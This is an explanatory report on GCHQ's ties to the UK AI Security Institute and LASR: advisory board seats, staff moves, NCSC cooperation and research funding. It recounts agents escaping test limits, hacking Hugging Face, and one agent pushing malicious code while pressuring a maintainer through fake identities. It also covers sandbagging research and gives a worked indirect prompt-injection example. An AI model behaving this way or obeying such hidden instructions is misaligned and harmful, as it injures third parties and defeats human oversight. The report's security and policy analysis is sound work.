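# GCHQ's role in UK AI security bodies under Anne Keast-Butler

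## What GCHQ, the AI Security Institute and LASR are

Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is the United Kingdom's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. It gathers intelligence from communications and equipment, and helps the government and the public protect theirs. Anne Keast-Butler has been its director since May 2023. Since then, the government has set up two bodies that work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. GCHQ has links with both but does not run either. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government team that tests AI models. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership of government, universities and industry.

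### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two functions. The first is intelligence. GCHQ may monitor, use or interfere with electronic signals and equipment, and extract information from them and from encrypted material, which covers interception, hacking and codebreaking. It may do so only for national security, for the country's economic well-being where people abroad affect it, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. The second function is to advise and assist the armed forces, the government and, where GCHQ sees fit, companies and the general public on languages, cryptography and protecting information.

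Much of the public advice comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which was set up in 2016. *What we do at the NCSC*, published by the centre, describes it as "a part of GCHQ". The NCSC publishes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps organisations recover after cyber attacks. It has its own chief executive, Richard Horne, and is far more public than the rest of GCHQ. Its website, which carries *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026), has a topic page on frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

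The Act places GCHQ under the authority of "the Secretary of State", in practice the Foreign Secretary, although GCHQ is not part of the Foreign Office. Ed Miliband has been Foreign Secretary since July 2026, according to the government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). The Secretary of State appoints the director, who controls GCHQ's operations and reports annually to the Secretary of State and the Prime Minister.

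Keast-Butler came to GCHQ from MI5, the domestic security service, where she was deputy director general. Merton College's *Mertonian Anne Keast-Butler becomes first female Director of GCHQ* (2023) says her appointment was announced on 11 April 2023 and that her MI5 job covered operational, investigative and protective security work, including the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She took over from Sir Jeremy Fleming in May 2023. She had previously spent two years on secondment at GCHQ as head of counter terrorism and serious organised crime. She was still director on 2 December 2026.

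### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside government. Its staff test leading AI models, often before release. They also research ways to make such models safer and brief ministers and allied governments on their findings. According to its "About" page, AISI receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.

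AISI has no regulatory powers. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe, and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. AISI sees unreleased models because the companies agree to show them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) points out that it cannot make a company hand one over. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British approach, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of a "power to stop".

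An official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham's government broke up in July 2026. Downing Street confirmed the end of a stand-alone science department, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). AISI's website still places it in the old department, including in the footer beneath *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI's two directors posted on 30 November 2026.

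Two days after the fact sheet, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave AISI's destination as the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two announcements are compatible, because the new office houses 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. Both described the move as still to come and gave no date. Since then, the Cabinet Office has published ministers' statements about AISI and announced its senior appointments. "The Cabinet Office" is therefore the better answer for the end of 2026, and the footer looks out of date. This matters because GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary, while AISI answers to the ministers at the Cabinet Office.

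The July 2026 changes also created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is easy to confuse with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. The older taskforce was a safety team that had Keast-Butler on its advisory board and grew into AISI. The new one's job is to direct the government's AI strategy, transform public services and promote growth. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it. The senior official in charge is Ollie Ilott, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

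AISI remains separate from the new taskforce, although both now sit in the same office. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists separate roles for Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, as vice-chair of AISI and security advisor to the taskforce.

### LASR

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership rather than an agency. It calls itself a "public‑private initiative" and says it launched at a NATO cyber defence conference in 2024. Universities and research institutes carry out the research, an innovation company called Plexal brings in industry, and the government is also a partner. Work under the LASR name is therefore done by one or more of these partners, on terms they have agreed.

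LASR also differs from AISI in purpose. It exists to strengthen national security and defence by detecting, disrupting and deterring threats "to and from AI", and to help British firms turn the research into products. AISI, which has no such commercial task, studies what the most advanced models can do and tells governments about it.

### AI safety and AI security

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The term "AI security" is less precise because people apply it to several different problems.

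One is protecting an AI system from attack, as when a company stops a thief from copying its model's weights. The weights are the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model.

Defending against attackers who use AI is different from protecting AI systems from attack. If a criminal gang uses a model to find a way into a hospital's network, the model is doing what its user wants, and the hospital needs defending. The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield for threats of this kind, a national scheme in which government and industry use AI for cyber defence.

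Keeping an AI system under human control is a different problem again, because control can fail without an attacker. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents a task, but no one had told them to do these things. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, described the episode in a House of Commons letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

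The categories overlap in practice. The July incident was a loss of control for OpenAI and a break-in for Hugging Face. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that existing security measures of the kind the NCSC recommends, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented that summer's incidents. That is a minister's judgement after the event, and Narayan also warned that the standard of containment will have to rise as models improve. Still, the judgement explains why a cyber security agency can help with loss of control.

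GCHQ can help with only part of the problem. AISI's research programme separates "control", which means overseeing an AI system even when it is somewhat misaligned, from "alignment", which means making the system behave as people intend. Locked-down test environments and monitoring help with control but do little to explain why an agent tried to get out.

LASR uses "AI security" mainly for cases like the stolen weights and the hospital. AISI uses it for the most serious risks from AI generally, including loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons. The statement that GCHQ "works on AI security" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which meaning applies.

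### Four kinds of link

According to AISI's founding paper of 2023, only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. This gave AISI a reason to want close relations with the security agencies. A body can get such knowledge in several ways, and what GCHQ gets in return varies.

| Link | What it consists of | What it gives GCHQ | What it does not give GCHQ |
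|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | GCHQ's people offer a view, on a board or through technical guidance | A hearing, and a chance to raise concerns early | The decision |
| Staff | Someone leaves GCHQ for the other body, permanently or on loan | A contact there who knows how GCHQ works | Authority over what that person does in the new job |
| Research partnership | GCHQ and others fund or carry out studies on agreed questions | Findings, and a say in the questions | Control of the partners or their conclusions |
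| Joint operational work | Staff of both bodies do a live task together, such as testing a model | First-hand knowledge of that task and a share in doing it | Authority over the rest of the other body's work |

Advice is the most modest of these. In 2026, an agent that AISI was testing acted beyond its operators' intentions. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Narayan told Parliament that AISI was tightening its test environments, "drawing on NCSC advice". AISI was responsible for making the changes.

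Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. He brought experience from GCHQ and presumably many of its ways of thinking, but he ran AISI within its own department, and GCHQ gained no right to instruct him.

In a research partnership, GCHQ has only as much say as the agreement gives it. A partner that pays for a study can choose the research question and may see the results before others do. The university doing the research still manages itself and its other projects.

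Joint operational work comes closest to shared control. It can extend to forming a single unit, such as the National Cyber Force, which runs Britain's offensive cyber operations. Martin (2026) reports in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* that the force's staff come from GCHQ, MI6 (the foreign intelligence service), the Ministry of Defence and the government's defence science laboratory. The force has a commander and a headquarters, and officials say it carries out operations every day. A few specialists from GCHQ and AISI who test a model together are also doing joint operational work, but they have not formed such a unit.

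None of the four links puts GCHQ in command of the AI Security Institute or LASR. The 1994 Act places GCHQ's operations "under the control of a Director", who can therefore decide what its people do, but it gives the director no such control over other public bodies. GCHQ's statutory functions are to gather intelligence and to provide advice and assistance, and neither includes directing a research institute in another department or a partnership of universities and companies. GCHQ could still have great influence without any authority, since an inexperienced organisation might follow all the advice it gets from a respected agency. Showing such influence would require evidence about particular decisions, beyond a board seat or a line in someone's career history.

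### Whether the NCSC's work is GCHQ's work

The NCSC is hard to place under these definitions because it is part of GCHQ. In August 2026 it published practical advice on how to deploy AI agents securely. Formally, GCHQ published that advice, since Keast-Butler controls the operations of the whole organisation and advising on how to protect information is one of GCHQ's legal functions. By the same reasoning, GCHQ has an advice link with AISI when the NCSC advises AISI.

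It would still mislead readers to write that Britain's eavesdropping agency had set out how companies should run their AI agents. Anyone can dispute or ignore the NCSC's public guidance, whereas GCHQ carries out interception and hacking in secret, and the targets have no such choice. The 1994 Act also limits GCHQ's intelligence work to three purposes, but this limit does not apply to its advice.

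People move between the two sides and evidently take their knowledge with them. Paul Chichester spent 25 years in offensive and defensive cyber roles, helped to found the NCSC and served as its director of operations. In December 2026 he left for a new post as GCHQ's first "Tech Fellow", working across the whole agency. *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) describes this as a move to the NCSC's "parent agency". Most people in the field would put it that way, although formally Chichester never left GCHQ. Keast-Butler welcomed his experience in "both cyber defence and offence".

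It is safest to name the NCSC wherever it did the work. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, and that is worth stating, but a claim that GCHQ's intelligence staff were involved needs separate evidence.

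## GCHQ's advice, staff and joint work with the AI Security Institute

### The External Advisory Board

GCHQ's link with AISI predates the institute. On 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the government team that grew into AISI, announced a seven-person advisory board in its first progress report. The board included Keast-Butler, who was four months into her job at GCHQ. Two other members held national security posts: Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The rest were Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning; Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges; and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare that autumn's AI Safety Summit.

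The taskforce wanted this mixture because several risks from frontier models involve national security. One of its examples was a model that approaches human ability at writing software and so makes cyber attacks easier, a subject on which GCHQ has expertise. The board's role was to advise, so Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, was presumably free to reject Keast-Butler's advice. Hogarth reported to the Prime Minister and the science secretary, and the science department's most senior civil servant was accountable for the taskforce's spending.

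She was still a member in May 2024, when Hogarth used the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) to thank the board for a year of support. He did not say what she or anyone else had advised.

Keast-Butler was on the advisory board in 2023 and 2024, but it is unclear whether she stayed on it. The board seems to have lasted until at least late 2025, because a version of the AI Security Institute's "About" page from Beaumont's time as interim director still described an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders". The page named only Bengio, so Keast-Butler may still have a seat, since the description would fit her, but it would fit Collins equally well.

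### Adam Beaumont's move to AISI and back

Beaumont moved from GCHQ to AISI in autumn 2025. AISI confirmed the move about a month after he started, and only after a news site asked, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He replaced Ollie Ilott, the founding director, who had come from Downing Street and left for a more senior AI post in the science department.

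At GCHQ, Beaumont had overseen work to understand AI threats and speed up the responsible use of AI across the national security community, according to his UK government biography, *Adam Beaumont*. He had also led an AI research lab and handled crises during major terrorist incidents.

Beaumont went back to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* describes him as returning to "a previous position at GCHQ", which makes his time at AISI look like a loan, although AISI had called him GCHQ's former chief AI officer. The difference matters a little because a director who expects to return to GCHQ has more reason to stay on good terms with it than one who has left for good. But even a loan would not show that Beaumont favoured GCHQ in any decision he took at AISI.

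His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser on AI who helped to set up AISI. De Zoete's appointment makes it harder to argue that GCHQ had gained control of the job. Nate Burnikell, who joined as chief strategy officer at the same time, had spent a decade in government departments.

The move shows that the government considered a senior GCHQ official suitable to run its main AI testing body. GCHQ probably gained from it, because Beaumont will have gone back knowing how AISI tests models and deals with the companies that supply them.

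AISI says that its policy, operations and strategy teams also have experience from "the national security community", a phrase that covers many organisations besides GCHQ.

### Joint work with the NCSC

Ministers had promised closer ties with the security agencies well before Beaumont arrived. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The government's accompanying press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists LASR and "the national security community" among the bodies AISI would work with, and promises that AISI would build on the NCSC's expertise. It does not mention GCHQ itself, MI5 or MI6.

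In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said AISI and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory would together assess "dual-use" scientific abilities in frontier models, meaning those that serve both legitimate research and weapons. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, including on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle gave the NCSC no comparable task. AISI would draw on the NCSC's knowledge to understand how AI could help people carry out cyber attacks, which amounts to an advisory role for the NCSC.

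In *Securing the age of AI*, Powell interviewed Kate, the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, whose surname he does not give. She said that government responsibility for AI safety testing "largely sits with" AISI. The NCSC works closely with AISI where their responsibilities overlap, particularly on models with strong cyber abilities and on how well guardrails stop models from helping with harmful requests. Kate was cautious about what testing can achieve, because test environments differ from real use and nobody can test for everything. She therefore wanted designers to make sure that a failure stays contained.

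Some of this cooperation has produced public work. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a blog post that AISI and the NCSC wrote together. The post covers how defenders can use AI to harden systems, find and investigate attacks, and automate part of the response. It is a modest but clearly documented example of joint work.

The exercises that AISI ran in 2025 may have involved GCHQ more directly. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported that AISI had held several exercises and briefings with "national security partners" and others in government, to plan for new AI capabilities and improve coordination in a crisis. He did not name the partners, and the only agency head he quoted was the director general of MI5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also refers only to AISI's work with "Britain's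 national security agencies". Neither account establishes that GCHQ took part, though it would be surprising if it had no role in any of this work.

### Cyber tests and incidents involving AI agents

Of AISI's work, its cyber tests seem the most likely to involve GCHQ, because they measure how well AI models can hack, which is part of GCHQ's own work. Many of the tests use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. The testers give an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave it to work through many steps by itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that both of these OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, no one was defending the network, and a setup error had given the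 models extra access at the start.

Kate's remark about working closely on models with strong cyber abilities comes closest to stating the NCSC's role in these tests. It could mean that NCSC staff help design the ranges, or that they read the results and comment. The NCSC also publishes its own warnings on the subject. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which it posted in December 2026, argues that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

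A test that went wrong in July 2026 shows more clearly who does what. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. To see the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. In ten of the runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

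In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. It investigated and found no real-world harm, though several cases came close to causing some.

AISI ran the tests in its own research environment, and its staff detected and contained the incident. It asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, for an outside review. In its published account, AISI mentions the NCSC only to recommend the centre's guidance and services to other organisations. The NCSC's known contribution was the later advice that AISI used to tighten its test environments.

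That advice probably resembled the NCSC's public statements. In the week that AISI published its report, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, commented on the unsanctioned actions of AI models. He called for "real-time oversight" and warned against relying on detection after the event, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026). AISI itself had no system for watching its test as it ran. General security checks caught the agent on 28 July, but its activity went back to 25 July. AISI promised to introduce real-time monitoring.

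By October the two bodies were also working together on how the country should respond to incidents. On 12 October they, the Cabinet Office and one other department issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the measures as changes to legislation, "new incident response and more". The same day the AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that Britain would look to its scientific and technical institutions, as well as the law, "to respond when things go wrong".

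Pairing the NCSC with AISI makes sense for incidents involving AI agents. When an agent breaks into a company's systems, the NCSC knows how to help the company recover, and AISI is better placed to work out why the agent did it and whether other models might do the same. If staff from both bodies handle such a case together, that will be stronger evidence of joint operational work than a joint announcement of plans.

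### Whether intelligence ties narrow AISI's work

Some observers think AISI's links with the security world have narrowed its focus. They argue that its new name and Beaumont's appointment moved it towards national security, that other harms received less attention, and that AISI became less open.

Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted Beaumont's appointment as a further step towards security and defence and away from AISI's original priority of safety, in line with changes at similar institutes abroad. Transformer's coverage was milder, saying that the appointment appeared to "cement" AISI's existing focus on national security and would probably strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies.

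The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the AI industry, had objected to the renaming itself, but on different grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), worried about AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory, which she took as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

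The taskforce's 2023 report had named Khlaaf as the leader of its joint work with the cyber security firm Trail of Bits, so she knew the institution's early history. Her statement does not mention GCHQ. She wanted closer scrutiny of AI in national security and had cautiously welcomed signs that AISI might provide it, so citing her as a critic of GCHQ's influence is a mistake. Her point about industry is arguably harder for AISI to answer, because AISI depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as AISI's new name.

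AISI has moved towards national security, but it had close ties to it from the start. Three of the seven people on the 2023 board, including Keast-Butler, held national security posts, though the government then put "safety" in the new body's name. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope." Kyle said in 2025 that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he said the new name better reflected what the team had always done. Hogarth, by then AISI's chair, also said that the focus had been on security from the start.

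These were the people responsible for the change, and they had an interest in making it look small. Beaumont was franker at the end of 2025, when he wrote that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". The criminal misuse team was new. But Beaumont's arrival cannot explain the shift in remit, because Kyle had announced it more than six months earlier.

Only some other harms lost out. The government said in February 2025 that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 taskforce had a broader scope. Its board included a GP to speak about everyday uses of AI, and a non-profit lent it two people to help develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. That answer has been weaker since the department's break-up. But he said AISI left bias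 out because its staff were scientists and should not act as politicians, a reason unrelated to intelligence agencies.

Loss of control stayed in AISI's remit. Kyle said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". In the year AISI changed its name, its researchers built a test for early signs that models can copy themselves and experimented with ways to detect models that hide their abilities from testers. They also published a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people. These subjects go well beyond hackers and weapons, though an intelligence agency might take an interest in any of them.

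The best evidence on this point is the letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. While "highly uncertain", they also thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, partly because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which brings closer the prospect of systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Beaumont had left by then, so the letter doesn't show what AISI would have said under him. But these are traditional AI safety concerns, and the letter is hard to reconcile with the idea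 that ties to GCHQ had made AISI neglect safety.

The complaint about openness is stronger, because outsiders have to trust AISI about the part of its work that is kept secret. In Munich, Kyle said that AISI would test models from any country, and that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The government's original case for AISI was partly that some tests require secret knowledge, and a published account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. This is a good reason to keep some results secret, and it would apply even if AISI had no links with GCHQ.

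AISI has nevertheless published a good deal, including under Beaumont. In December 2025 it released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. AISI also gives away much of its testing software. It disclosed the July 2026 incident within about a week, even though the incident was embarrassing. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of giving agents internet access. Downing Street published the directors' letter the day after it was dated.

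## GCHQ as a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government listed GCHQ as a partner in LASR from the start, which gives it a more formal place there than in AISI. GCHQ's work at LASR is harder to establish because ministers have said little about it, although the universities and Plexal have described their own work in some detail.

### The launch

Pat McFadden, a senior Cabinet Office minister and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, announced LASR at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference in London on 25 November 2024. *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech to the NATO Cyber Defence Conference* was mostly about Russia, which had attacked Ukraine's electricity grid and mobile networks and was also targeting NATO members. He warned that adversaries could turn AI into a weapon too. His one example was North Korea, which the United States had accused of using AI to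 develop malware faster and to look for security gaps. He said Britain therefore had to stay ahead in a "new AI arms race".

McFadden did not mention GCHQ. ADS's *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, advance publicity from the defence industry's trade body, quotes him as adding that AI could help intelligence agencies collect and analyse intelligence, but that line is missing from the published speech. The line suggests that someone in government saw a use for LASR in GCHQ's intelligence work as well as in cyber defence, but it is about AI in general and does not assign LASR any such project.

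LASR has no single site. Oxford does much of the research, and in January 2025 Plexal opened a shared office, the LASR Hub, in east London. The minister placed the laboratory "at the University of Oxford", but LASR (2024) reasonably cut those words when it quoted him in its launch notice.

### Public money and industry's share

The first £8.22 million came from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across several departments. The government called its model "catalytic", meaning that public money pays for the first researchers and programmes, and companies then invest because there is existing work to join. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* says "substantial industry participation" is expected. LASR's *Open Call for Sponsorship* (2025) invited companies to respond by the end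 of March 2025.

Cisco, the American networking company, became the first technology partner that May. McFadden (2025) announced the deal in *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, along with another £7 million of public money over the next financial year, bringing the announced total to about £15.2 million. He also said LASR had so far funded ten PhDs at Oxford, nine researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, and research at eight other universities, including Queen's University Belfast and Lancaster.

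It is difficult to judge whether the catalytic model, which was supposed to attract investment, has worked. Cisco's *Strengthening AI Security* promises expertise and collaboration but gives no sum, though a company can be a useful partner without paying much.

### What each partner does

*Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) lists ten partners at the launch. Work began the following month, and Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes how the four organisations outside government divided the work.

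| Partner | Stated part in LASR |
|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Ten doctoral students across five science departments; studies of AI supply chains and national preparedness |
| Alan Turing Institute | Research on weak points and interference in AI models, and on safeguards against misuse |
| Queen's University Belfast | Research that combines AI with cyber security; a workspace for companies and academics |
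| Plexal | Bringing in companies, running programmes for them and turning research into products |
| Cisco, from May 2025 | Expertise, challenges for researchers and companies, and a demonstrator in North West England |
| GCHQ and the NCSC | Working with Cisco to expand LASR's capacity for research |
| The Foreign Office, the former science department, the defence science laboratory and AISI | Partners at the launch, with no separate task announced |

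The government listed GCHQ and the NCSC separately, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ. This may mean GCHQ takes part through more than its public cyber security arm, or it may only reflect the NCSC's better-known name. Oxford's list also includes both, but leaves out AISI and the defence laboratory.

Belfast's work before LASR gives an idea of what these tasks involve. Its researchers were studying AI malware detectors. An attacker can alter a malicious program so that it still works but the detector classifies it as harmless, and the researchers wanted detectors that resist this. They were also trying to verify mathematically how the AI models in autonomous vehicles behave together.

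### GCHQ's own part

The most specific statement about GCHQ is in McFadden's speech of May 2025. He said Cisco would collaborate "with GCHQ and the NCSC, and other partners" to expand LASR's capacity for research and innovation. LASR's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security* likewise describes a joint effort by Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC. These sources are good evidence of a research partnership, but they don't show whether GCHQ contributes staff, data, money or only a list of problems.

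Other descriptions are vaguer. Both Plexal and the Turing have referred to LASR's "intelligence agencies" without naming any, and LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* calls all the public bodies "HM Government". TechRound, a small news site for start-ups, reported that GCHQ and the defence laboratory offer expertise in applying the research. That is plausible, but TechRound gave no source. Keast-Butler attended a LASR roundtable in 2025.

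Indirect evidence suggests that GCHQ's cyber arm, the NCSC, helped to shape the research questions. In August 2024, three months before the laboratory's launch, the Alan Turing Institute invited proposals for AI security projects costing £50,000 to £200,000 each. Its *Defence & Security Grand Challenge* (2024) describes the projects as part of a multi-year programme that worked closely with "UK Government agencies". One of the research problems starts from NCSC guidelines, which advise developers to log a model's inputs and watch for changes in its outputs. The programme's researchers had already tried to detect attacks from inputs and outputs alone. They now wanted to know what else they could detect by looking inside the model, for example by recording activations, the internal values that a neural network computes as it processes an input.

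A piece of NCSC advice became a research question. The Turing's later tasks in LASR, such as detecting interference and building safeguards, closely match headings in this call, and LASR probably continued the same programme with more money. The link to GCHQ is only an inference, because the guidelines are public and researchers can build on them without asking the NCSC.

GCHQ may also have an interest in using the research offensively, which the universities do not share. The law lets it interfere with equipment for intelligence purposes, and knowing how to deceive an AI system is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. However, the programmes that LASR has publicised are defensive.

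### Research and programmes

The best-documented programme is the 2025 Opportunity Call, which Plexal led with support from Cisco. It invited small and medium-sized companies with ideas for securing AI agents to apply by 9 July, and ran for ten weeks from August to the end of October. According to Cisco (2025), the chosen companies would receive funding, mentoring, desks at the LASR Hub and a secure testbed for validating their work.

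The call covered three problems. The first was how agents find and authenticate each other, since a criminal could, for example, impersonate a supplier's sales agent to deceive a company's purchasing agent. The second was how to protect the data that agents look up and process, and the third was tools to secure the systems that agents run on. Ten weeks is enough time to build a prototype but hardly enough to settle any of these problems.

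LASR kept to similar subjects in 2026. Its *Advancing knowledge. Driving growth. Securing the future of AI* lists calls on agents and on AI infrastructure, which both ran from January to early March, and one on AI supply chains, which ran from March to July. Its *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* has the same three headings and explains in a sentence or two why each matters, but reports no findings.

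Independent work supports this choice of subjects. A Lancaster University team reviewed more than 9,100 AI security sources for the science department. The university's *Lancaster researchers identify 'blind spots' in AI security research* reports gaps in research on infrastructure and on the origins of models and data, and significant gaps in research on agents. Lancaster has received LASR funding but does not present the review as a LASR project.

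The same caution applies to Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which took on national preparedness as a LASR subject. GCSCC's *AI Cybersecurity* describes a draft tool that countries can use to assess how ready they are for AI's effects on cyber security. The tool may well be LASR's most tangible research output so far, but the centre credits it to a programme with the UK government and does not mention LASR.

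Most of this research protects AI systems from attackers, whereas McFadden had justified LASR mainly by the danger of attackers using AI. In its August 2024 call, the Turing put off most technical work on AI-driven attacks for the first year because much of it was speculative and could be sensitive, which may explain the difference. The balance may have changed since, and research on AI-driven attacks is also the least likely to appear on a public website.

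### What the NCSC wants solved

In October 2026 the NCSC announced a new chapter on AI in its research problem book, a list of questions it wants researchers to work on. Two of its staff introduced the chapter by saying that frontier AI was rewriting what is possible for attackers and defenders alike. The book is the NCSC's own list rather than a LASR call for proposals, though an academic could use LASR funding to work on one of its problems.

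Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, had warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up.

Kate, the NCSC technical director whom Powell interviewed, also raised the problem of provenance. There is no international agreement on how to record where a model and its training data came from, even though the data affects how the model behaves. One research question in the Turing's call is whether someone who receives a model of unknown origin can tell from its files if an earlier owner merely fine-tuned it or planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. Kate added that most recent "AI supply chain attacks" were ordinary attacks on software. Peter Garraghan,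 who runs the AI security company Mindgard, made a similar point at LASR's first public evening, where he said that most of the problems he saw came from badly built software, according to Plexal's *Exploring the future of AI security as LASR Lates launches in London*.

The other problem she raised, indirect prompt injection, does come from how language models work. She did not mention LASR, but she said the government was paying for fundamental research into new vulnerabilities, in house and with universities and industry.

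### One attack, several researchers

If a company gives an AI assistant access to its email, an attacker could obtain the company's contracts without stealing a password or breaking into the network. The attacker sends an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the contracts to an outside address. When the assistant reads the invoice to summarise it, it may treat the hidden text as an order and send the contracts because, as Kate explained, a language model does not fundamentally distinguish between data and instructions.

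The NCSC's first concern would be how the company can limit the damage. Kate suggested filtering inputs and separating agents by privilege, so that the agent that reads mail from strangers cannot send mail. She did not think the weakness would be easy to eliminate.

LASR's researchers could work on the weakness directly. The Turing might look for traces of the attack in the model's activations, and a small company in Plexal's programme might build a product that checks each action before the assistant takes it. Josh Collyer, a security researcher at the Turing, explained at the same LASR evening that a permanent repair is hard because engineers can write, test and install a patch for ordinary software, but nobody has a way to patch a neural network as simply.

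AISI would be more interested in what the most capable models do under such an attack. Its testers might ask whether hidden text can get a model past its safeguards and make it help with a cyber attack or a weapon. Its control researchers might ask whether monitoring would stop an agent that had begun to act against its operator. For them, containing an agent that follows an attacker's order is much the same problem as containing one that misbehaves unprompted.

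### Overlap with AISI, openness and size

The day after LASR's launch, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (Telecoms.com, 2024) said that AISI "seems to cover a lot of the same ground" and called the announcement vague about the threats. Both criticisms were reasonable. On the first, the Turing's call included a section on testing frontier models' cyber abilities and analysing their safeguards, which is close to AISI's main work.

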